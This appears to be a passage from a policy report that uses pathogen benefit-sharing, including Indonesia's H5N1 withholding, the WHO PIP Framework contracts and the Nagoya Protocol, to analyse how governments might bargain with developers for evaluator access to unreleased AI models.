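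In 2008, Indonesia shut out a US Navy laboratory in Jakarta that had analysed biological samples for decades. Indonesia agreed to publish genetic sequences through a new database but still withheld most physical samples. Database users had to consult the supplier before publishing or making patent agreements. By May 2009, negotiators had settled much of the text, but not the contract. Developing countries wanted the contract to require recipients to provide benefits, and developed countries refused.

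WHO member states finally agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in April 2011. Gostin and Fidler (2011), in *WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, call it a landmark because it was the first international agreement on sharing both influenza viruses and benefits. They also note that the framework as a whole is not legally binding and that wealthy countries did not commit to donating any of the vaccine they buy. The framework's contracts with vaccine makers are binding, though that does not guarantee they work. Kamradt-Scott and Lee (2011), in *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, think the framework set aside a diplomatic stand-off without achieving genuine reform.

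Indonesia therefore gained a lot by withholding samples: a place on the agenda, a tracking system, money for vaccine production and eventually a framework. But it waited more than four years, during which the world had less information about a virus that might have caused a pandemic. Garrett and Fidler called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". Indonesians would have been among the first victims if the virus had begun to spread between people.

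### What happened in the 2009 pandemic

A different virus, H1N1, caused the 2009 influenza pandemic and spread quickly around the world. Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, reports that countries with cases sent samples to WHO without asking for benefits in return. Developed countries placed large advance orders and bought virtually all the vaccine that manufacturers could produce.

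Developing countries then had to rely on donations. The United States pledged a tenth of its vaccine in September, but in October its health secretary said at-risk Americans would come first. Donors made their pledges only after learning that adults needed one dose instead of two, which doubled the supply, and that the virus was fairly mild. Even wealthy allies could not count on one another. Australia's government told the manufacturer CSL to supply Australia before exporting to the United States, and Canada chose a Canadian supplier partly because it feared other countries would block exports. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Members Near Deal on Framework for Flu Pandemics* (2011), the country that provided the vaccine strain was among those that struggled to get vaccine.

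According to Irwin, Indonesia sent WHO no samples of any kind in 2009, but its refusal probably made little difference because there were so many other sources of H1N1. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes a similar case with Zika in 2016. Brazilian law had slowed foreign researchers' access to samples, but talks with Brazil became redundant once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where the CDC could collect its own samples.

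Withholding a resource gives a country leverage only while the resource is scarce and others want it. In 2006, wealthy governments were afraid of H5N1, and Indonesia had the most virulent strain. Supari seems to have understood that her leverage depended on controlling it. Elbe suggests this is why she wanted the American laboratory out of the country and told Indonesian researchers to refuse foreign donations.

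Scarcity probably got the talks started, but it doesn't fully explain why they led to the 2011 agreement. In 2010, after H1N1 had shown that wealthy countries could get both samples and vaccine on their own terms, Fidler saw no clear route to a deal. Governments still reached one the next year. They may have worried that the next dangerous virus would emerge in another country willing to withhold it, or they may have wanted to restore trust in the network.

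### When both sides would accept a bargain

Suppose a government wants to test an unreleased model. The developer would bear a cost in possible leaks, delay and lost secrecy, so it should grant access only if the benefit offered is worth more than that cost. The government should offer no more than access is worth to it. A bargain is therefore possible only if

cost to the developer < benefit to the developer,

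and

cost of providing that benefit < value of access to the government.

In an example with invented numbers, staff time and delay would cost the developer $1 million. The developer also estimates a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $300 million, which adds an expected loss of $3 million, so it wants at least $4 million. The government values the warnings it would get from testing at $10 million. Any cash payment between $4 million and $10 million leaves both better off, and they might settle on $7 million.

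The result changes if either side has another option:

| Situation (all figures invented) | Least the developer would accept | Most the government would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other options | $4 million | $10 million | A deal, perhaps at $7 million |
| An ally will share test results worth $7 million to the government for free | $4 million | $3 million | No deal |
| The host state offers the developer contracts worth $8 million if it keeps foreign evaluators out | $12 million | $10 million | No deal |
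| The developer will lose $20 million in sales if it refuses | Nothing | $10 million | Access without payment |

In the second case, the government can already learn most of what it wants, so its own tests add only $3 million of value. In the third, the developer would give up $8 million by agreeing, on top of its other costs. The last case shows how a condition of sale works. Granting access costs the developer $4 million and refusing costs it $20 million, so it would agree even if the government offered nothing.

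The best argument for offering expertise or data is that payment in kind can produce a deal when cash would not. For example, fraud records might cost the government $1 million to prepare but be worth $5 million to the developer. If the deal cost the developer $4 million, the records would cover that even if the government had only $2 million to spend.

Real negotiators would not know most of these numbers. A developer has reason to exaggerate the risk of a leak, and a government cannot easily say what a test is worth before seeing the results. But the example shows why Indonesia's position weakened in 2009. Other countries were supplying H1N1 samples for free, so nobody had reason to pay Indonesia for more.

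Developers start with the kind of leverage Indonesia had in 2006 with its H5N1 flu samples, because a new model with unusual abilities is scarce and in demand. A government that wants access must offer something equally hard to replace.

### What states could refuse a developer

Few things meet that standard, and some would cost a government more to withhold than it could gain:

| What a state could withhold | Who has it | Whether the developer could go elsewhere | What withholding would cost the state |
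|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The European Union, India and other large markets | Not for the same customers | Use of the model, and perhaps American tariffs |
| Steps in making advanced chips | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Often not for years | Major exports and good relations with Washington |
| Sites and electricity | Canada, France and Scandinavia, among others | Usually, at a higher price or after a delay | Investment in data centres |
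| Testing skill and incident records | Britain and a few others; many countries for local records | Often, except for local records | Fixes that would protect its own citizens |

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. In 2024, Belfield compared their supply chain with trade in nuclear goods. Each export-controlled nuclear item had 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies. Belfield thought this was unlikely to change soon, because the industry had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build.

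The four suppliers in the table therefore have more lasting leverage than Indonesia did. Unlike H1N1, a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, can't spread to a country that would share it.

This leverage would be hard to use to get evaluator access, however. If the Dutch government stopped exports of lithography machines to get a few weeks of access to a model, it would damage a leading Dutch industry, harm chipmakers in friendly countries and invite retaliation from the United States, which also controls important parts of the supply chain. Washington might reasonably conclude that a threat to do this was a bluff. A smaller threat would be easier to believe, such as refusing to tighten export controls on China again without a role in testing.

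Market access probably gives more leverage over a developer than chips do, but it gives less leverage over the host state, which may care more about keeping a dangerous capability secret than about one company's foreign revenue.

Sites and energy give a government leverage mainly before construction. A developer choosing between Canada and Norway can use each country's offer to seek better terms from the other, but it can't easily move once it has spent billions on a data centre. A government that wants evaluators on site should require them in the original permit or contract, because adding the demand later might gain it access to one data centre but scare off the next investor.

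Buying large numbers of chips can leave a country dependent on its suppliers, even if it looks like a source of strength. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on their supply. They have money to offer American companies, but Washington can refuse them chips more easily than they can find equally good ones elsewhere.

Britain's recovery of access in 2026, without any known trade, fits none of these categories neatly.

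Most countries have much less leverage. Talks on the pandemic treaty suggest that even among developing countries, those that are already stronger can bargain for more. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* finds that Brazil's public investment in health and drug production puts it in a stronger position than Namibia to negotiate benefits, although Namibia also has a benefit-sharing law. In AI talks, a country that already has trained evaluators and a sizeable technology market would presumably do better. A country with neither could still offer local incident records, but a developer that earns almost nothing there may not think they are worth the effort.

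### Whether a coalition could pool its leverage

Many other countries were willing to vote with Indonesia. Other developing countries backed its draft in 2007, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which had well over 100 members, supported it the next year. This support helped turn a dispute between one government and WHO into a negotiation among all of WHO's members.

But no other country formally withheld its samples. At the Jakarta meeting, every other delegation agreed to keep sharing H5N1. They had good reason to, because WHO's laboratories could warn them about changes in the virus, and refusing would have drawn criticism for uncertain benefits. A government could support Indonesia's demands in Geneva and leave Indonesia to take the risks of pressing them.

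An AI coalition would have the same problem if its leverage came from something each member could supply separately. Suppose ten countries agreed to withhold their fraud records until a developer admitted their evaluators. The developer could offer one country early access and get much of what it needed from that country alone. Supari turned down a private offer from WHO, but it would be unwise to count on ten health or technology ministers doing the same.

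Markets combine better because each country that joins adds to the sales a developer would lose by refusing, so a coalition can survive a few departures. European Union members also apply the same law, which makes it harder for a developer to win over one government at a time. Smaller countries would add little to the sales at stake, but they could still take part in a joint evaluation if the larger members let them.

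Many steps in the chip supply chain are essential, so one supplier country can hold up production alone. Supplier countries would need a coalition mainly to protect themselves from retaliation, since Washington would find it harder to punish four close partners than one. The group is small enough to make an agreement possible. However, these governments joined American chip controls partly because they value their alliance with the United States, and each might prefer a quiet arrangement with Washington to a public confrontation.

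The most promising coalition would therefore combine a few large markets with one or more chip suppliers. It could probably get access from a developer that was free to give it. Its chances of getting access over the US government's objections are much less certain, and would depend on whether Washington needed the members' help with something else. The coalition would also have no obvious reason to look after countries outside it. The Netherlands could secure a place for its evaluators and leave Malawi's out, as wealthy countries reserved vaccine for themselves in 2009.

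Any such coalition would do better to agree on terms before a frightening new model arrives. Fidler expected a deadlier influenza strain to make wealthy countries less willing to share vaccine, because they would value their freedom of action more. A model much better at attacking networks would make access more valuable to other governments, but it would also make a leak more damaging and give the host state more reason to refuse.

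## Whether standard contracts deliver both access and benefits

Countries with enough leverage to get a deal would still need terms that hold when one side no longer wants to keep them. The best evidence comes from the PIP Framework's contracts for access to influenza viruses, which more than 100 companies and research institutions have signed.

### How a non-binding framework creates binding duties

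The World Health Assembly adopted WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) as a resolution, which does not bind WHO's members. Under the framework, countries "should" promptly send in samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but only "as feasible". The assembly has even less power over vaccine makers, which are not members of WHO.

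The framework gets binding promises through contracts. When a country's laboratory sends a sample to WHO's network of influenza laboratories, the country agrees that the network may share it with recipients who accept a standard material transfer agreement (SMTA). A vaccine maker that wants the virus has to promise something in return. Walckiers and colleagues explain that these agreements bind both providers and users under private law, like an ordinary commercial contract.

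Suppose a clinic in Vietnam finds a patient with a new strain of bird flu. Vietnam's national influenza centre sends a sample to a WHO collaborating centre, perhaps in Tokyo. Scientists there study it and may prepare a candidate vaccine virus, a modified version that is easier to grow in large quantities. SMTA 1 covers the transfer to Tokyo because both laboratories belong to the network. If a British vaccine maker then asks for the candidate virus, it must sign an SMTA 2 with WHO. A public online system records both transfers. The contracts cover physical virus material but, as *Navigating the policy landscape* notes, not sequence data.

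### SMTA 1: between laboratories in the network

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1)* is between a "Provider" and a "Recipient", both of which must be laboratories that WHO has designated or recognised. Laboratories don't have to sign it, because they accept it when they accept WHO's terms of reference for their role in the network. There is therefore nothing to negotiate when a new virus appears. The current term runs to the end of 2031.

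The provider agrees in advance that any laboratory in the network may receive the virus on the same terms, and that outsiders may receive it if they have signed an SMTA 2. The provider cannot add its own conditions, such as the veto over commercial use that Indonesia wanted.

SMTA 1 addresses Indonesia's complaint about late offers of co-authorship. A laboratory that receives a sample must try to involve scientists from the supplying laboratory "to the fullest extent possible" and must credit them in publications.

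The intellectual property clause is weaker. Neither laboratory "should seek to obtain" rights over the materials, and rights obtained before the framework was adopted remain valid.

Laboratories that disagree about a transfer must first try to resolve the dispute themselves. Either can then take it to WHO's director-general, who may recommend a solution and must report the dispute to the World Health Assembly. After a serious breach, the director-general can suspend or revoke a laboratory's WHO designation. This would harm the network as well as the laboratory, because WHO might lose its main source of samples from that country.

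### SMTA 2: between WHO and outside recipients

The parties to SMTA 2 are "WHO and Recipient". The country that supplied the virus is not one of them.

SMTA 2 leaves a lot to negotiate for a standard contract. Eight of its 14 numbered articles consist of a single line, "To be agreed by the parties," including those on liability, duration, termination, governing law and force majeure (which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing).

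The article on what the recipient owes is more detailed. A maker of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two of six options. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023) tabulated the 14 contracts with such companies that were then on WHO's website:

| Option | What the maker promises | Contracts that included it, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
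| A1 | Donate at least 10% of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO | 14 |
| A2 | Reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices | 14 |
| A3 | Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine | 0 |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices | 0 |
| A5 | License its technology to makers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms | 0 |
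| A6 | License its technology to those makers, or to WHO, without royalties | 0 |

"Real-time" means WHO receives its share as the vaccine comes off the production line, not after other customers have theirs. The 10% is negotiable, since a footnote allows a range of 5% to 20%.

Companies have negotiated smaller commitments. The two options would total 20% at their stated rates, but 12 of the 14 companies promised 10% in total, and nine of those 12 promised to donate 8% and reserve 2%. Sanofi promised the most, with 7.5% for each option. A 2% reserve is below even the footnote's minimum, and only Sanofi and Thailand's Government Pharmaceutical Organization reached 5% on both options. WHO presumably preferred a small promise to none. Knowledge Ecology International points out that the contracts are voluntary, so companies are more likely to sign when the obligations are low.

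Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, need to choose only one option. They can license technology, donate or reserve test kits, or help developing countries with laboratories and know-how. Two of these makers had signed contracts by 2023. Becton Dickinson promised to donate 25 million syringes, and Quidel promised to reserve at least 250,000 test kits at affordable prices.

Universities and research institutes only have to "consider contributing", but 29 of the 76 that had signed have offered something, usually training, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. One result was a workshop on laboratory quality and safety, run with the University of Siena, for 13 people from 12 countries, including Indonesia.

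SMTA 2 also requires recipients to handle the virus safely, and normally lets them pass it only to others that have a contract with WHO. Unlike SMTA 1, it has no clause discouraging patents on the materials. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), the assembly closed one way of avoiding the contract in May 2019 by requiring organisations that use the virus only indirectly to sign an SMTA 2 in some circumstances.

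### Cash every year and vaccine in an emergency

Companies also pay WHO a yearly Partnership Contribution, which is separate from SMTA 2. Under the framework, every maker of influenza vaccines, diagnostics or drugs that uses WHO's network is supposed to contribute. Their contributions together should equal half the network's running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' share would be roughly $28 million a year. WHO divides this amount among the companies according to their nature and capacity.

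Most of this money is for use before a pandemic. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025), its progress report for 2024, lists the purposes as helping countries prepare, responding when a pandemic comes, and running the framework's secretariat. The framework's main text has no penalty for companies that don't pay, but WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that they have paid $350 million in total, an average of about $25 million a year since payments began in 2012. It also reports that the framework has supported 86 countries.

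So far, the contracts have secured only promises of vaccine. The framework originally called for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, 50 million to contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. The contracts instead provide what Hampton and colleagues call a "virtual" stockpile, which will contain no vaccine until a pandemic starts and factories begin to make it.

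WHO says it has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The antivirals are an advance, since no antiviral maker had signed by February 2023. The 11% is close to the average pledge in the 14 contracts, so it may be a share of the signatories' output rather than the world's.

The number of doses this would provide is harder to estimate. WHO says its 15 contracts with vaccine and antiviral makers secure about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. That estimate dates from June 2017 or earlier, since Access Accelerated's *NCD Resource Library* gives the same figure for that month, when there were only 11 contracts. WHO distributed 78 million doses in the 2009 pandemic. If that is the baseline, the contracts would provide a little over 310 million doses, enough to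 protect about 155 million people at two doses each, which is fewer people than live in Nigeria.

### A worked example

Suppose a vaccine maker can produce 40 million doses a month and has promised to donate 8% and reserve 2%. Its first doses are ready in the fifth month after WHO selects the pandemic strain, and it keeps producing through the tenth. The production figures and dates are hypothetical, but the percentages are the most common in the real contracts.

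Each month, WHO would receive 3.2 million donated doses and could buy another 0.8 million at an affordable price. Over six months, it would get up to 24 million of the 240 million doses produced, enough for 12 million people if each needs two. If the maker instead accepted both options at their stated 10% each, WHO would get 48 million.

The contract's main attraction is probably its timing. WHO would receive its first four million doses in the fifth month, at the same time as governments that had placed orders, whereas in 2009 poorer countries had to wait for donations.

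The result is much worse if the government where the factory is located bans exports for the first three months of production:

| Months after strain selection | Doses produced | WHO's share without a ban | WHO's share with a three-month ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–7 | 120 million | 12 million | 0 |
| 8–10 | 120 million | 12 million | 12 million, or 24 million if the maker catches up |

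Even if the maker later supplied every missing dose, the first of them would arrive three months late, and by then the worst of the pandemic might be over in some of the waiting countries.

### Why access is more secure than benefits

The most thorough criticism of these contracts is *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (2019), by the legal scholar Rourke. It concludes that in a pandemic the framework will safeguard access to virus samples but may be less effective at getting vaccines and antivirals to the countries that need them. SMTA 1 secures the viruses for WHO and SMTA 2 secures them for companies, but neither creates a direct contract between the country that supplies a virus and the company that uses it.

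The consent clauses support this conclusion as far as access is concerned. A country agrees to onward transfer when its laboratory sends the sample, months or years before anyone knows whether the vaccine will arrive. It has no right to take the virus back if a company fails to deliver. WHO also encloses a notice with each shipment telling the recipient that it must sign an SMTA 2 in exchange for using the material. This suggests that a virus sometimes arrives before the recipient has signed, although SMTA 1 makes the contract a condition of the transfer.

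Access is not completely secure, because a government could still withhold a sample, as Indonesia did, though withholding matters less once a virus has spread widely. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* reports that in 2009, before the framework existed, the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains had the pandemic virus within days of its reaching WHO's collaborating centres.

The benefits depend on later production. CSL Seqirus's British subsidiary promised WHO 12.5% of the pandemic vaccine it makes, which is worth nothing if the factory produces nothing. The company also has other customers. CSL Seqirus (2025) says it works with more than 30 governments on pandemic preparedness. It has agreed to be ready to make and deliver pandemic vaccine rapidly for the European Union, and Britain has its own claim under the UKHSA's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity and production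 and supply* (2023). If these governments together want more than the remaining 87.5%, the company won't be able to supply both them and WHO in full.

If a company breaks its promise, only WHO can enforce the contract. Suppose Vietnam supplied the strain, and the British maker sold every dose to wealthy countries. Vietnam could complain to WHO, but it could not bring a case against the company under the contract. WHO could try to negotiate and then go to binding arbitration. But arbitration often takes many months, and money awarded after a pandemic would not vaccinate anyone during it. WHO could also threaten to withhold future viruses, but the company would already have the one it needed.

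An export ban is harder still to deal with, because the company may not have broken its promise. Contracts that WHO has signed with vaccine makers define force majeure to include embargoes, requisition and acts of government. If a government seizes the vaccine or forbids its export, the company does not have to compensate WHO for the delay. Neither the contract nor the framework binds the government, so WHO can be left without the vaccine even though nobody has breached either document.

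Governments have put their own populations first, as Australia did with CSL's vaccine in 2009. In 2021, India's export ban stopped the Serum Institute of India from delivering COVID-19 vaccine to COVAX for months. The Serum Institute has promised WHO 10% of its pandemic influenza vaccine, but that promise would not prevent India from banning exports again.

Technology licences would have provided better protection, because a maker in Senegal or Indonesia that already knew how to produce the vaccine could supply its own country even if other countries banned exports. Unfortunately, none of the 14 makers chose either licensing option.

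### The case for the contracts

WHO mainly replies that an imperfect promise made in advance is better than asking for help during an emergency. It expects the contracts to provide "predictable access" to vaccines, antivirals and tests. Otherwise, it would have to compete for vaccine with governments that have much more money. WHO also reviews each manufacturer's contract at least every four years, so the two sides can renegotiate if the company's business has changed. This reduces the risk that a pandemic begins and nobody knows how to carry out a contract signed a decade earlier.

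Hampton's *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* (2023) reports that all the major influenza vaccine makers had signed an SMTA 2 by then. The contracts remain valid even if a company stops using physical samples. Hampton is still pessimistic about the framework because WHO has repeatedly failed to get large enough commitments.

The framework's supporters can also point to work already done. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. Bolivia's national laboratory network credits the framework with better diagnosis and staff training. The head of Egypt's drug authority says it helped Egypt become the first African country to reach a high WHO rating for regulating both vaccines and medicines. A regulator with that rating should be able to approve a pandemic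 vaccine sooner. WHO collected these tributes for an anniversary, so they are not an independent evaluation. However, *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that experts who reviewed the framework after five years also called it an "essential instrument".

These are good arguments for the Partnership Contribution, which pays for laboratories and training in ordinary years. They are much weaker evidence for the vaccine promises, because those promises haven't been tested in an influenza pandemic. The last influenza pandemic came two years before the framework, and the framework didn't cover COVID-19 because a coronavirus caused it. Rourke's prediction is untested for the same reason. Companies might deliver everything they promised, particularly in a mild pandemic with plenty of vaccine, but the experience of 2009 and 2021 makes that seem unlikely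 in a severe one.

### Who performs first

Under these contracts, the country with the virus performs first, and if the company's promise later fails, the company still has the virus.

Whichever side performs first in a contract for access to AI models would risk the other side not delivering what it promised. Suppose a government gives a developer its fraud records in January, and the developer promises several weeks of deep access to its next model in June. By June the developer has used the records to improve its safeguards. If it then offers only three days of ordinary queries, the government can stop sending new records but cannot recover the old ones. If the developer goes first, the evaluators may learn what they wanted, and the government may then delay the public contract it had promised.

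The host state could also intervene between January and June, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A developer would probably insist on a clause excusing it in that case, as vaccine makers did. The government that shared its records would then receive nothing in return, and the developer would not have broken the contract.

Both sides can limit these losses by exchanging a little at a time. If the records are worth $4 million to the developer and the government hands over a quarter of them before each of four tests, the government risks only $1 million worth of records at a time. The Partnership Contribution works similarly, since companies pay a moderate amount each year and keep using the network.

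Instalments help less when one matters far more than the rest. A vaccine maker has to keep its promise during a pandemic, when its own government may want every dose. A developer might likewise grant access to several ordinary models but refuse it, perhaps under orders, for one with an alarming new ability, which other countries would have the most reason to test. A government that expects this should withhold something the developer will want at that moment, such as permission to sell the new model in its market.

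## Whether conditions on access slow research and raise money

No influenza pandemic has tested the PIP contracts, but countries have exchanged other genetic resources for benefits under the Nagoya Protocol since it took effect in 2014. Supporters of a bargain expect conditions on access to produce benefits, while supporters of unconditional sharing expect mostly paperwork and delay. Governments' first full reports on the Protocol, many published in 2026, provide some evidence on both expectations.

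### How one exchange works

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a plant that grows in western Cameroon. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), written for the second official review of the Protocol, describes the rules in both places. (The CBD is the Convention on Biological Diversity.) The company would go through four steps:

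1. It applies for prior informed consent to Cameroon's competent national authority, the office that decides on access. The consent lasts a year.
2. It uses that year to negotiate mutually agreed terms with whoever provides the plant, perhaps a village. Cameroonian law requires the contract to say how the company will use the plant sustainably and share the benefits.
3. Once it has both the consent and the contract, it can request a permit. If Cameroon publishes the permit in the Protocol's online database, the ABS Clearing-House, the permit can serve as an internationally recognised certificate that the company obtained the plant legally.
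4. Back in France, it declares that it has taken care to follow the rules, once during the research and again at the final stage of product development. A "checkpoint", an authority that France has designated for the purpose, collects the declarations.

Under one Ethiopian agreement, the user paid $50,000 at the start and owed $2,000 a year plus 3.5% of net profits. If the product earned a net profit of $200,000 a year (an invented figure), Ethiopia would receive $140,000 over ten years. If the product never reached the market, Ethiopia would get little beyond the first payment. This risk may be why access fees and other upfront payments are the most common kind of monetary benefit.

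Each country has its own version of the procedure. Of the Protocol's 142 Parties, 74 say they require consent in at least some cases, and 21 say they never do. Palau's law lists 14 things that every contract must cover. South Korea has six checkpoints in different ministries. A company that wants plants from several countries has to learn several sets of rules.

### What the Protocol has paid

In July 2026, Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling who advise industry, published an analysis of 103 national reports. They found that countries with ABS laws had received about $54 million in monetary benefits. Sixty-five countries had such laws, but only 22 reported receiving any money, and five of those received about 92% of it:

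| Country | Reported benefits | Period covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 years | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 years | $80,000 |
| All 22 countries | $54 million | 8.5 years on average | $6.2 million |

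This total averages about $96,000 a year for each of the 65 countries with ABS laws. The CBD Secretariat reached almost the same total, about $53 million from 23 countries. Both counts rely on what governments reported, so their agreement supports the lawyers' arithmetic but doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

The reports are incomplete. South Korea keeps its figures secret to protect companies' trade secrets, and South Africa leaves out payments made directly to the people who harvest plants. Dozens of Parties had not reported at all. A private contract that a government never heard about wouldn't appear either. The secretariat's total is the midpoint between a high and a low reading of ambiguous answers. Brazil's figure overcounts, because the 25 years it covers began long before the Protocol took effect.

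The biggest omission is non-monetary benefits, which fifty-nine countries reported. The most common were research results, joint scientific work and training. In Malawi, for example, foreign partners trained local researchers in genomic analysis and paid for several doctorates. Nobody has estimated what these benefits are worth in money, and many governments think others undervalue them.

But even counting the omissions, the Protocol probably raises little money compared with what is needed. Even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be about $60 million a year, whereas countries estimated in 2022 that protecting biodiversity needed another $200 billion a year.

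Following the rules is also expensive. According to Van Vooren and Gevrenova, a large company can spend between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year on compliance, and a few spend more than $10 million. One of those few would spend more than all 22 countries together receive in a year. These estimates come from the lawyers' own practice, and their firm sells advice on compliance. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of a United Nations biodiversity fund, and both lawyers favour a multilateral system over country-by-country deals. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on their highest figures, since twenty companies spending $300,000 each would match the countries' yearly income.

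This gives little reason to hope that conditions on access to AI models would bring poorer countries a large share of developers' revenue, but more reason to hope for training and shared results, which far more countries have received. A government without trained evaluators needs these anyway.

### Measured delays and feared delays

Seasonal influenza provides most of the documented cases of delay. A sample that arrives after WHO's meeting to choose vaccine strains is of little use for that season. GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol* (2019) described several cases:

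| Where | What the rules held up | Length of delay | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Shipment of a candidate vaccine virus to manufacturers | Three months | French law under the Protocol |
| Switzerland | Use of a WHO-recommended virus for manufacturing | Three weeks | Doubt about the consent procedure and about who counted as the "user" |
| Southeast Asia and South America, late 2018 | Samples from national influenza centres | Long enough to miss the vaccine meeting | Conflict with new ABS laws |

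The Swiss delay is the most surprising, because Switzerland required neither consent nor a contract for benefits. People still spent three weeks working out whether its law applied and to whom. Unclear rules can evidently slow an exchange even when the provider is willing to give the resource away.

GISAID runs a database for sharing virus sequences and offers its own approach as a better model than the Protocol, so it has a stake in the argument. The drug industry's federation, IFPMA (2019), told the World Health Assembly that some countries had stopped sending seasonal samples, but didn't name them. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* repeats the French and Swiss cases two years later, which adds no new evidence. But WHO also expressed concern about delays in obtaining strains for seasonal vaccines, according to the American Society of International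 Law's *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security*.

The cases therefore seem real, but they are few. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* reports that WHO's network had at least 146 national influenza centres in 2019. Nobody has shown that more than a handful of them sent samples late because of ABS laws, and these accounts don't measure whether the vaccine was worse as a result. GISAID also mentions a 30-day delay in choosing one vaccine strain, but doesn't attribute it to the Protocol.

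Defenders of the Protocol distinguish seasonal from pandemic influenza. People's Health Movement's *14.4 The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021) complains that critics wrongly applied survey findings on seasonal viruses to pandemic ones. The activist network says nobody has identified delays with pandemic influenza, and it credits the PIP Framework for this. This is some evidence for standard terms, though no pandemic has tested them and they can't force a country to send samples. In 2018 China withheld samples of H7N9 bird flu from the United States and Britain. It gave no reason, so it is unclear whether ABS rules were a factor.

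In early 2019, WHO's Executive Board considered whether to extend the framework to seasonal viruses but was unsure how to proceed, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Sceptical on Changes to Flu Framework Sends Issue to WHA*. The framework still covers only viruses with pandemic potential.

Other warnings concern possible delays. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, a 2020 paper by employees of the vaccine maker Seqirus and a WHO laboratory, says that a company using a virus from a member country would need a bilateral agreement within three months of receiving it. The paper warns that this could hinder sharing but reports no case in which it had. It also overstates the requirement, since some countries do not require consent.

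*Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* relays an argument by IFPMA's head that, had China followed the Protocol when COVID-19 emerged, it could have begun separate talks with every interested country before sharing the virus's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists instead published the sequence little more than a week after the first report of the outbreak. A country may waive its own right to consent, so the article's conclusion that such rapid sharing breaches the Protocol is hard to accept.

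The risk of delay may nonetheless be growing as more countries pass laws. The 2026 review *Navigating the policy landscape* examined all 193 UN member states and confirmed that 93 had binding rules covering pathogens, while three more were unclear. Many of the 93 restrict access and require permission in advance, but they differ on sequence data, contracts and penalties. The review counted laws, so it doesn't show how long anyone waited for access.

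A project that needs permits under several countries' laws can easily run late, even when each office is fairly prompt. Suppose, hypothetically, that a scientist needs five permits, each with an 80% chance of arriving within a month. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that all the permits arrive in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An emergency exemption would help. Under the Protocol, countries should consider the need for fast access when health is at risk, but only 42 of the 142 Parties told the CBD Secretariat that they had done so.

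### The defence from provider countries and indigenous peoples

Provider countries and indigenous peoples' organisations mostly want governments to carry out the Protocol properly. The *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (August 2026) expressed concern at the moderate progress on traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge of which plants treat a fever. The forum asked for more training and for indigenous peoples and local communities to participate fully in developing access procedures.

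The official review's key findings, which the forum attached to its statement, support the complaint that users' countries do too little checking. Only 46% of Parties had set up a checkpoint. The figure was 94% in the group that includes Western Europe, but a checkpoint isn't necessarily effective, and checkpoints worldwide had published few notices about how people were using genetic resources. Countries worried about misuse abroad then adopt more cautious access rules. On this account, companies face red tape partly because their own governments don't check on them.

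That is plausible, though nobody has estimated how much more money better checks would bring in. Providers also cite a lack of funding. Their offices depend on short-term projects and lose trained staff, and some have nobody who can negotiate with a biotechnology company. Money is also slow to arrive, because most permits cover non-commercial research and a commercial project may take many years to produce a product.

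Costa Rica's case suggests that time and experience have a limited effect on income. The country has made commercial agreements since the 1990s. The early ones, with drug companies, brought in little. In the past decade it has turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner, yet it receives only about $742,000 a year. Better funding and enforcement would probably raise the Protocol's income, but they seem unlikely to make it a major source of money.

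An Indian diplomat told WHO's Executive Board that WHO's review of the Nagoya Protocol seemed to focus on laws that impede the sharing of pathogens and to leave benefit-sharing aside (Permanent Mission of India, *The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*). The criticism is fair because a review that counts only delays will make any condition look harmful, and it applies equally to an analysis that counts only dollars.

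The right to consent can also be valuable when it brings in no money. A community that can refuse a project can insist on credit for its knowledge or keep a sacred plant out of commerce. Some communities write protocols that tell outsiders what the community values and how to approach it. Van Vooren and Gevrenova accept that the Protocol "was never only about finance".

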